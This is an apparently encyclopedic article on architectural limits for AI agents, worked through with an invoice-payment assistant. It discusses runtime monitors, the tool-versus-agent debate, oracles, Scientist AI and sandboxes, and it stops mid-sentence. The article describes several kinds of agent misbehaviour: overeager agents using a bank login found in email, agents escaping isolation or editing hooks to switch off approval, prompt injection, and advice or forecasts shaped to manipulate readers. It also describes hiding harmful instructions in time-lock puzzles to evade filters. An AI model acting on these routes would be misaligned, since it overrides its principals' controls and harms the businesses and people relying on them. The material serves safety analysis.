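# Architectural limits on AI agents as safety properties: no execution, human review, and planning kept apart from action

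## The three limits, and when a limit counts as a safety property

An architectural limit on an AI agent is a restriction that developers build into the software around a language model so that the agent cannot take certain actions, whatever text the model produces. Three such limits recur in work on agent safety. Developers can give the agent no means to act, send its output to a person as a recommendation, or finalize its plan before it reads anything an outsider might have written. Each limit makes the agent somewhat less useful, but people accept this because the limit is supposed to hold even when the model gets something badly wrong. How well it holds depends on assumptions that a real deployment may not meet.

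### Agents, tools and an invoice

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "send this email", and the harness carries it out and passes the result back. The loop repeats until the task ends. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly defines a tool-calling agent as a model with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating a call. Because only the harness accesses the file or the mail server, a tool call has no effect unless the harness offers that tool and runs the call.

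Tool results come back as text, so anyone who can get text in front of the agent, through an email or a web page, can plant instructions in it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model may follow those instructions as if its user had given them. Better training is only a partial defense, because a model cannot verify from the content alone whether a claim of authority inside it is genuine. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) makes this argument about content that arrives through an agent's memory.

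Suppose a company receives supplier invoices by email and wants an assistant to deal with them. It could build any of these:

- A paying assistant, which reads the mailbox and has a payment tool. It opens an invoice, works out the account and the amount, and pays.
- A drafting assistant, which reads the same mailbox but has no payment tool. It fills in a draft payment, and a clerk checks the draft and makes the payment at the bank.
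- A fixed-plan assistant, which has the payment tool, but whose steps a planner writes down before anyone opens the mail. The planner sees only the clerk's request. Its plan might run: open today's invoices, extract the account and amount from each, pay. The harness runs those steps and no others.

The drafting assistant combines two limits. It has no execution capability, so it cannot change anything outside the conversation unless a person carries out the change. It is also an advisory system, whose only intended output is a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Either limit can occur alone. A read-only search assistant cannot change anything, but nobody approves its answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has powerful tools, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default the agent asks the user for approval before it runs commands or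 modifies files. Once the user approves an action, the harness carries it out.

The fixed-plan assistant is an example of plan-action separation, in which the component that decides the steps neither handles untrusted content nor carries out the steps. CaMeL is a well-known design of this kind. *ConfGuard* (2026) summarizes CaMeL as drawing the plan from the user's trusted request and running it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from.

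### Events that never happen, given assumptions

The term "safety property" comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where it has a narrower meaning than "safe". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe it as a rule that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Write $\sigma$ for a whole run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any continuation. A rule $P$ is then a safety property if, for every run,

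$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

A rule is a safety property if any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "No payment leaves without a clerk" is an example. Alpern and Schneider would call "Every supplier eventually gets paid" a liveness property instead, because an unpaid supplier could still be paid later.

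Applied to an agent, a safety property takes the form "event E never happens, for any model output, given assumptions A". The words "for any model output" distinguish it from a trained tendency. A trained model might refuse 99 bad invoices out of 100, but that rate describes only the invoices people tried, and a fraudster who can send a thousand emails can keep trying until one is accepted. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the GPT-4 period, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that a model developer could not deterministically guarantee a model's behaviour to downstream companies and users. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a requirement a model may interpret probabilistically supports no formal guarantee until someone turns it into a symbolic specification, which something independent of the agent should enforce.

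The invoice designs support quite different claims.

| Design | Event E | Assumptions A |
|---|---|---|
| Paying assistant | The company pays a bill it does not owe | The model never outputs a wrong payment call. This is the very thing in doubt, so there is no safety property here |
| Drafting assistant, as a system that cannot execute | Money leaves the account without a clerk making the payment | No remaining tool can pay by another route; the model cannot alter the harness; bank credentials are out of its reach |
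| Drafting assistant, as a system under review | The company pays a bill it does not owe | Every payment goes through the clerk, and the clerk recognises and rejects every bad draft |
| Fixed-plan assistant | The harness runs a step that was not next in the plan | The planner saw only trusted text; the harness follows the plan exactly |

An assistant that can make payments can still have weaker safety properties. One example policy in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) caps the total transferred to any one recipient within a day. The cap limits how much can be lost to each recipient per day, but it does not prevent a wrong payment.

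The company most wants the human review claim, but that claim depends on a person paying attention, which is a weak basis for a guarantee. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The claim for the fixed-plan assistant does not cover where the money goes. If a fraudster emails an invoice with his own account number on it, the harness follows its plan by opening the invoice, extracting the account number, and paying him. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models the dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model answers questions about untrusted text, and explicitly lets the attacker choose the answer. To protect the destination, the company needs a further rule on the arguments of the payment call, such as requiring the account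 to appear in a supplier register. It then has to assume that nobody can get an account added to the register by email.

### How a monitor enforces such a rule

A runtime monitor is trusted code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties if they have no information beyond the steps a program has taken so far and can do nothing but stop it. Schneider's standard example is a two-state automaton for the rule "no Send after FileRead". It starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the second state at the first file read. The second state has no transition for a send, so the automaton halts any program that attempts one.

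A fence on an agent is the same device. It is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw tools for the rest of a run, for example once the agent has read untrusted content. The capability monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) keeps a set of tools that the agent may use and removes a fixed subset when the agent reads untrusted content. For an invoice assistant, the set might begin as {read mail, pay} and shrink to {read mail} when the assistant opens the first email. Within one run, the assistant could then pay a known supplier before reading mail but not after.

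It follows from Schneider's analysis that ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a developer can always remove another tool from an agent without weakening the guarantee. Even a policy that permits no runs at all satisfies every safety property, so a safety guarantee doesn't show that the agent is still useful.

The other consequence is that an information-flow rule such as "The contents of the mail never influence the payments" is not a safety property, because no single run shows whether it holds. Checking it requires comparing what would have happened with different mail. Monitors enforce such rules indirectly, by enforcing something stricter. The event in the table for the fixed-plan assistant is an example. If every step is the next one in a plan that existed before the mailbox opened, and the plan has no branch that depends on the mail, then an email cannot add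 a step or change the order, though it can still change the values.

Schneider also requires that the monitor be able to stop the program, that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor see every relevant step. He stresses the last condition because a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and the definition of "send" has to cover them all. The definition of "pay" has to be just as broad. An assistant without a payment tool may still have a shell from which it can reach the bank's interface, or an email account whose messages the bank treats as orders. Developers can close such routes in the list of tools, in the monitor, or in a sandbox, which is an operating-system or network boundary that restricts what a process can reach.

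### Four causes of harm, one place to stop them

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal but taking more initiative than the user would approve, as when an invoice assistant finds a bank login in an old email and uses it to settle an overdue bill. It may make an honest mistake about the consequences, for example because it takes a live supplier for a test entry. A prompt injection may redirect it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates each model for it.

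A missing payment tool stops all four threats at the same point. The harness receives a request for a tool that does not exist, so the request fails regardless of why the model made it. Anthropic reasons the same way about its own product, where the defence is to block the action whichever threat is behind it.

Blocking actions from outside the model is not enough to make a limit a safety property. In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, a second model replaces the human approver and classifies risky actions before they run. In a small sample of 52 real overeager actions from the company's internal use, it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, a judgement that a rule about which tools exist does not require.

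The cause of harm does matter to the assumptions. An assistant that follows an attacker's instructions, or a goal of its own, might look for another way to pay, while one that has confused two suppliers will not. Shavit and colleagues warned that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents grow more capable, since an agent could send an email, which is allowed, and persuade the recipient to do what the agent cannot. The drafting assistant could write to a second clerk that a payment has already been approved and must go out today. The resulting payment would be an indirect effect, a change in the world that comes from output nobody meant as an action. Another example is a data leak triggered when a screen displays a link.

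### Where the limits sit on older scales

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying it out. The paying assistant automates all four. The drafting assistant automates the first two and proposes a decision, but the clerk makes the final choice and carries it out. The fixed-plan assistant also automates all four, but it chooses its steps before it acquires information. That order protects the plan but stops the assistant from adapting to what it reads.

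Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. A clerk who used to process invoices now checks automated processing, which is a different job that people may do less well.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to clear a blocker or sign off a consequential action, and an observer can read the logs and press an off-switch. A company could run the paying assistant with an observer. The clerk beside the drafting assistant is harder to place. He is an operator if he opens each invoice and works out for himself what the company owes,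 but closer to an approver if he glances at the draft and copies it into the bank's form, even though the software is identical in both cases. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also distinguishes agency, which depends on the tools an agent has, from autonomy, which is how far it operates without its user. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has little agency but much autonomy. Removing a payment tool reduces agency, and adding a reviewer reduces autonomy. Fixing the plan in advance limits how the agent can use its tools, and it need not involve the user again once the run starts.

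### What different kinds of evidence can show

A claim that E never happens given A can fail because the inference from A is invalid or because A is false. Proofs deal with the inference. They can cover every possible model output, which testing cannot, but they apply to a mathematical description of the agent, and the installed software may not match it. They may also depend on a component whose behavior is unproven. *What Can Be Enforced?* considers the rule that an agent never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list. Enforcing this rule requires a classifier to identify personal data, and the guarantee covers only text the classifier labels that way. The paper therefore says that "certified" does not mean "universal semantic safety".

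The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors give guarantees over one step or a short horizon, and that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions to the safety of whole tasks at scale. For example, ten payments could each go to a registered supplier and stay under the cap, but settle bills the company had already paid.

System analysis gives direct evidence about A by examining the tools, permissions and network routes of an actual installation. It can find a forgotten way to pay, but it can seldom show that no others remain. The search is far more convincing when the agent has three tools than when it has a shell.

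A test result means something different for a deterministic check than for a defence that relies on a model's judgement. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records and removed no file outside its authorised scope in 1,350 trials. The paper calls this "a correctness result, not a robustness estimate", because the checks are deterministic and the trials mainly confirm that the code does what it should. However, 31 of 42 trials that worked through a legitimate channel ended in the deletion of a file inside the authorised scope. When a defence relies partly on a model's judgement, a benchmark gives a success rate against the attacks its designers thought of, and a new attack can change that rate. Benchmarks also measure how many tasks an agent can still finish under a limit, which a safety proof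 does not.

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch bad drafts and how often they let a dangerous command through, though participants in a study may be more alert than a clerk who has already checked hundreds of invoices. Usage records from real work show whether people keep a limit switched on, but not what would have happened without it. Field studies in places such as hospitals can measure outcomes, but they measure the combined effect of the tool, the staff and the workplace. An incident shows that some assumption failed at least once, and a good report identifies which one, but it gives no failure rate because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Some questions, including the choice of E, have to be settled by argument first, because a perfect guarantee against unauthorised payments does little good if the main danger is what the assistant persuades people to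 do.

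## The argument over AI that advises but does not act

People were debating whether advice-only AI would be safe years before anyone built agents from language models. Most of them had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Nobody could test such a system, so they relied largely on reasoning, much of which applies equally to an assistant that drafts payments.

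### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for AI that does not act. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed MIRI, which hoped to build a "Friendly" AI agent whose goals would match human values. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool.

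Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He argued that such a program has no reason to trick the driver, because it contains no instruction to make the driver go anywhere.

He described tools and agents as sharing a first step, which finds the action $A$ with the highest score $P$ given a fixed set of data $D$:

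$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A; D).$$

An agent then executes $A^*$, while a tool shows a person $A^*$, its probable consequences, and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate choosing $A^*$ from executing it, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to explain. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring options before acting. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it, or use a small set of actions that programmers had approved in advance.

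Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group Karnofsky was criticising, replied that the explaining step is much harder than it sounds. A driver can check a route on a map, but a chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, and a biologist cannot tell from a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but then the score depends on what the reader comes to believe, and the search may favour explanations that produce whatever beliefs score well. In Yudkowsky's view, someone still has to specify mathematically what a good suggestion is, which is nearly as hard as specifying good goals for an agent. He also denied that software normally just gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking first.

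Karnofsky later moved some way towards his critics. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave his reasons in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He also thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He still saw potential in the tool approach, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

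Language models partly fit Karnofsky's picture. A developer can remove the execution step by deleting ordinary code from the harness, but the model does not produce a readable table of options and scores. Training also matters to the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that one of the two main forces in training current general-purpose systems is the aim of giving answers that human raters will like. A model trained that way has been optimised for its effect on readers before any developer decides which tools to give it.

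### The oracle, a confined system that answers questions

The oracle proposal starts from a more pessimistic assumption than Karnofsky, who imagined a system with no goals. An oracle may be a powerful system with goals of its own, and its builders confine it to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyse methods of controlling such a system and conclude that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

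*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" but "not particularly safe". People who consult an oracle can still fall into a trap, succumb to social engineering or become dependent on it. Taking actions away from a system cannot add to the harm it does directly, so the comparison is sound if everything else stays the same. But if people trust an oracle more because it is confined, and so consult it about more important matters or check it less, it could do more harm overall.

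The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised other worries in his book *Superintelligence*, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises. An oracle rewarded for correct answers could steer its users towards easy and useless questions, or try to make the world simpler so that it is easier to predict. Even an oracle that stays confined can serve a malicious user. Some questions allow a safeguard, because people can easily check the answer even when it was hard to find.

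### Gwern's argument that agents will win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. It grants that tools might be safer and argues that people won't stick to them. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want outcomes, not advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive.
2. A person who must approve every step slows the system down. As the system improves, that person corrects fewer errors and eventually introduces more than he removes.
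3. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run.
4. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool does.
5. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and usually better, both at getting things done and at working things out.
6. Markets and military rivalry favour whoever uses the better system.
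7. So a world that relies on tools alone is unstable.

The claim that an agent can always behave like a tool is nearly true by definition, and Gwern calls it a trivial proof. But it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also shows only that an agent can perform at least as well as a tool, and it leaves out harm. A company might reasonably accept slightly worse invoice processing if that meant never losing its bank balance.

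Most of the other premises are empirical, and whether they hold depends on the field. Amdahl's law implies that if human approval takes up a share $h$ of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system prevents it from running more than twice as fast. That limit would cripple a high-frequency trading firm but hardly matter to a company that pays its suppliers once a month.

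Gwern argues that human approvers become a liability, pointing to "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess gives quick, clear results for measuring the human contribution, unlike many of the decisions that companies want people to review.

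The premise about learning is the most original part of the essay, and it has good support from statistics. An experimenter who can direct more samples to the options that are hardest to measure may gain 50% or more over one who must divide the samples evenly. But Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention mechanisms, by which a network focuses its computation on the relevant parts of its input, and choices about how long to compute. Neither requires the ability to execute actions in the world. A drafting assistant can spend longer on a confusing invoice without being able to pay it. Only some of the advantages, such as running experiments in the world, conflict with a ban on execution. Read-only access to the internet falls in between, because a request for a web page can carry information out.

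Usage records could show whether competition actually erodes the limits. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents in some places, though he expects the pressure to persist. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator, described a milder form of the same pressure. He routinely writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

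### Armstrong's argument that a tool may recommend an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, gives a different reason why tools might not remain tools. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include money, energy, social influence and the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is likely to use the tool as an agent.

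The argument requires only a search that includes the tool among its possible resources and a score that doesn't penalise plans that use it. The tool need not desire anything, although the title suggests a desire. A plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice, without openly recommending that the owner hand over control.

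The recommendation might be sensible. Suppose the company asks its drafting assistant for the cheapest way to pay suppliers on time. An obvious answer, and quite possibly a correct one, is to give the assistant the payment tool and stop paying a clerk to copy its drafts. The guarantee that no money leaves without a clerk holds until a manager accepts that suggestion. Armstrong's argument leaves the logic of the guarantee intact but gives a reason to doubt that its assumptions will last.

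A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and then stop would not propose an agent that carries on indefinitely. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits how long the tool runs, not what the plan contains. He called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a related earlier one, and accepted that how far a toy example generalises to real systems was an open question. That depends on how actual planners work, including whether they model themselves as something the plan can use, and on whether owners approve the plan.

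### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of non-agentic AI for the era of large neural networks. Their proposal, called Scientist AI, has two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by estimating each answer's probability given those theories. Training rewards the system for good explanations of what people do and say, whereas the usual training rewards imitating or pleasing them.

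In the Scientist AI proposal, agency is a matter of degree and depends on three factors: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (the extent to which it pursues outcomes) and intelligence (its knowledge and its ability to reason with that knowledge). On this account, a superhuman system is dangerous when it has both wide affordances and its own goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances and aims to remove the goals.

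They argue that removing affordances is not enough, because removing all of them is very hard. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. An AI that answers questions can still affect the world through the operators it interacts with, even in a sandbox. If it also had goals, it would pursue them through its conversations with operators.

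The proposal tries to keep goals from emerging by fixing the training objective independently of anything that happens in the real world, so the system gains nothing by changing the world to fit its answers. The objective also has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power brings the system closer to that solution and therefore makes it safer. This guarantee would hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a system with a finite budget only approximates it. That is weaker assurance than the absence of a payment tool, which a developer can verify by reading an agent's short list of tools. In the paper, Scientist AI is a research plan, and its safety rests on theory.

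People can also easily add goals to a system that has none. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The person and the system together would then form an agent. A harness turns a language model into an agent in almost exactly this way. They conclude that misuse needs separate measures, such as security around the system, legal rules and further technical safeguards.

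### The objection to using it as a filter

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and allow the action only if the risk is acceptable. In symbols, it allows action $a$ in context $x$ when

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, x) \le \tau,$$

where people choose the tolerance $\tau$. This is a runtime monitor whose rule depends on a prediction, so it is only as good as the prediction.

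Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that no such filter can be reliable in general. Their main theorem concerns filters on the prompts that go into a model, and the proof rests on a time-lock puzzle. This is a piece of cryptography that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only through a long computation. The standard construction asks for

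$$x^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever knows the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must perform $t$ squarings one after another.

The attack hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. An ordinary text generator makes random choices between words. The attacker replaces that randomness with the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. A large model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle from the wording, takes the time to solve it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle and, under the cryptographic assumption, cannot tell that the prompt contains one.

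A further theorem covers filters on outputs. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter computes for longer than the model does. Ball and colleagues apply this to the suggestion that one Scientist AI could propose experiments while a more powerful one checks them for danger. The checker may miss some dangerous proposals, and if a Scientist AI would never produce deceptive proposals, they ask why it needs a checker at all. They also note that Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it guards, and ask why anyone who had such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent.

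The Scientist AI paper answers that last question by offering guardrails as a pragmatic option in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks. The people who need the guardrail may not be the ones who decided to build the agent. The theorems also show that unfilterable models exist without showing that any particular model is unfilterable. Ball and colleagues admit that their constructed models behave in contrived ways, but respond that contrived attacks have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people regarded as a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

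Another option is to give up some usefulness. The prompt theorem applies only to filters that let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it could fail to cover a guardrail that refuses whenever it is unsure. Such a guardrail might, however, refuse a great deal of legitimate work.

The theorems do not apply to a limit that never judges content, such as the absence of a payment tool. But the result about outputs is a problem for advisory systems, because a human reviewer faces much the same task. If no efficient procedure can distinguish some harmful advice from good advice, a human reviewer is unlikely to do so by reading it carefully.

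### How advice reaches the world

The recurring objection in this debate is that advice has effects because people follow it. Gwern makes this objection using Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Its purpose is to give directions that countless drivers act on, and they change the traffic when they do. Advice can do harm in at least three ways, and making an AI unable to act helps to a different extent with each.

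When an AI can only advise, people have a chance to catch its mistakes before acting on them. If a drafting assistant misreads an invoice and proposes paying €9,100 instead of €1,900, nothing is paid until a clerk acts, and the clerk may notice the error. But as Gwern observes, the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check it. Checking also gets harder as the advice becomes more valuable. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post remarked that driving directions are probably fine, but that people may carry out a large, complicated plan without understanding why it works, and that most of the benefit of a very capable adviser would come from such plans.

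**Advice optimised for its effect on the reader.** Suppose the company trains its assistant on whether clerks approve its drafts. Clerks are more likely to approve a confident summary than one that mentions a doubt about the bank account, so training may favour leaving the doubt out. This can happen without anyone intending it, and every sentence in the summary may still be true. Gwern credits Armstrong with the point that a summary can omit the downside that matters most to people, or frame a plan as attractively as possible.

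Removing a system's ability to act doesn't address this case. It may even make the reader more important to the optimisation, because the system's output can then produce a result only through the reader's decision. Karnofsky's defence, that a tool has no instruction to maximise anything by influencing people, assumes that developers trained the system that way. A developer can support this assumption by scoring advice against the facts of the invoice instead of the clerk's reaction. Experiments can measure how well current systems persuade people.

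**Self-fulfilling predictions.** A forecast can also cause harm when it is accurate and nobody has optimised it to persuade. Let $q$ be the published probability of an event and $f(q)$ the probability of that event once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if

$$f(q) = q,$$

and more than one value of $q$ may satisfy this. Imagine a service that predicts whether suppliers will go bankrupt. If it gives a supplier a 5% chance of failing, customers keep ordering and 5% is correct. If it says 90%, customers cancel their orders and 90% is correct. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a system trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that leaves the supplier in business. A reviewer who compared past forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong either.

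Removing execution does not prevent this effect, because publishing a prediction is enough to cause it. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI instead predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence, which removes the loop through $f$. They would also add a guardrail to withhold predictions likely to influence events in ways that break ethical guidelines, such as forecasts that could sway an election. However, a counterfactual forecast may be wrong about the actual world once people read it. For example, a map that predicts traffic as if nobody used the map could send many drivers down the same quiet street and congest it.

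Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, builds a similar idea into the reward of an oracle. With some small probability $\varepsilon$, a device erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle later earns a score $S$ for how well the erased answer $a$ matched the outcome $Y$. If someone does read the answer, the oracle's reward is a constant $c$, whatever it wrote. Its expected reward is then

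$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S(a,Y) \mid \text{unread}] + (1-\varepsilon)\,c.$$

Only the first term depends on the answer, so the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read it. This removes the incentive to write self-fulfilling forecasts or manipulate readers. In the discussion thread *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether an oracle could give up reward now to influence people and collect more later. The reply was that the design assumes an oracle whose reward covers a single episode and which has no interest in anything beyond it. That assumption concerns what training has produced inside the system, so inspecting its list of tools cannot confirm it.

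## Removing execution: where the limit is enforced

The company wants to know whether the assistant can cause a payment. Anyone can quickly check the assistant's list of tools and confirm that it has no payment tool, but whether it can still cause a payment depends on which part of the system blocks payments and on what the remaining tools can do together.

### Five places to stop a payment

If the company doesn't want its invoice assistant to pay anyone, the easiest approach is to write "never make a payment" in the prompt, but this limit depends entirely on the model obeying it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes models' vulnerability to prompt injection to the fact that they receive trusted instructions and untrusted content as one sequence of tokens. Even without an attacker, instructions given at the start of a long session become less effective. *Building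 Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) calls this "instruction fade-out" and counters it with reminders during the run. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

Leaving the payment tool off the model's tool list means relying on the harness, rather than the model, to enforce the limit. The harness has to build the right list and reject calls to any tool not on it. A confused or hijacked model can still use every tool that remains.

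If the company wants the assistant to make some payments, it can keep the tool and have a runtime monitor refuse the others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and lists what must then work: the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor itself. Every request must also pass through the monitor, as Schneider required. One way to ensure this is to make the tools refuse unapproved calls. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the software that executes actions accepts only a call with a signed authorization for that exact action, and a failure in the authorization process counts as a refusal.

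Fatmi, whose company develops Faramesh, reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. In the same tests, however, "executor coverage" was 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid authorization. Fatmi attributes these executions to faults and malformed requests injected for the test, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can bypass the monitor.

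Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules it is given. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within policy, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

The company could also give the assistant a bank login that can view accounts but not make payments. The bank would then reject any payment attempt, so the limit would hold even if the harness had a bug or included a forgotten tool. This depends on the bank's permission system and on the assistant not having access to a login with more permissions. An overeager assistant that finds such a login in an old email can use it to get past the limit. Credentials are also coarse. Fatmi observes that identity systems govern who may act, which doesn't settle whether a particular action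 should happen. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials issued for one task and one resource.

A sandbox is the only one of these limits designed to hold when the agent writes and runs its own programs, because the operating system checks what a process tries to reach, whichever tool started it. A harness does not provide this isolation by itself, according to OpenAI's guide. With a sandbox, the company has to trust the operating system, the network rules and any service the sandbox can contact. The model can still damage anything inside the sandbox by mistake, or deliberately attack the sandbox itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a hostile process that can make any call to the operating system, and cites OpenAI agents that bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure.

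Developers usually combine several of these. OpenDev, the open-source coding agent that Bui describes, has five layers: instructions in the prompt, restricted tool lists, an approval system, checks inside each tool, and hooks, which are scripts that users add to run before or after a tool call. Bui presents the layers as independent, so that one can fail without weakening the other four. But a hook can override an approval decision, and OpenDev reads hooks from global or project settings. If an agent could edit those settings, it could use a hook to switch off the approval system.

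### Leaving a tool out or refusing to run it

OpenDev has tried two ways of keeping its agent from changing code while it plans. At first, the main agent switched into a restricted mode, using four tools to enter and leave the mode and to create and edit the plan. Sometimes it failed to leave, and a person had to step in. Bui replaced the mode with a separate agent, the Planner, whose schema (the set of tool definitions its model receives) contains only read-only tools. The Planner cannot write, Bui argues, "because write tools do not exist in its schema", whereas a permission check would have to block each attempt.

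This design is sensible. The old permission check had to be right on every call, but it relied on a record of the current mode that could be wrong. Fixing the Planner's tool list before it starts removes the need for that record. It also lets the Planner run alongside other agents, and it replaced four planning tools with one. But the failure that prompted the change was an agent stuck with too little power, so Bui's experience is better evidence that leaving tools out is simpler than that it makes the limit harder to bypass.

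Leaving a tool out of an agent's list also requires developers to implement a check. All of OpenDev's agents share one registry of tools, and a filter decides which tools each model is shown. A model can still write a call to a tool it was never shown, perhaps because the name appears in a file it has read. For the call to fail, the harness must look the name up in that agent's own list and not just in the shared registry. This check is very simple, which is a real advantage.

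*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon in which a tool that an agent may not use is "absent rather than refused". For the tools that are present, the harness checks the scope of each call again before the call reaches the operating system. L3M represents each permission as a token, a value that a tool needs before it can access files or the network. A network token, for example, names the hosts that the tool can reach. Tool code that would forge a token does not compile.

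More seriously, OpenDev's Planner is not quite read-only, because it writes its plan to a file. Once the user approves the plan, the main agent carries it out with every tool available. An instruction planted in the code that the Planner reads could therefore become a step in the plan. Whether it takes effect depends on the user's review and the checks on the main agent.

Let $E(T)$ be the set of effects that some sequence of calls to the tools in $T$ can produce. Removing a tool $t$ rules out an effect $e$ only if

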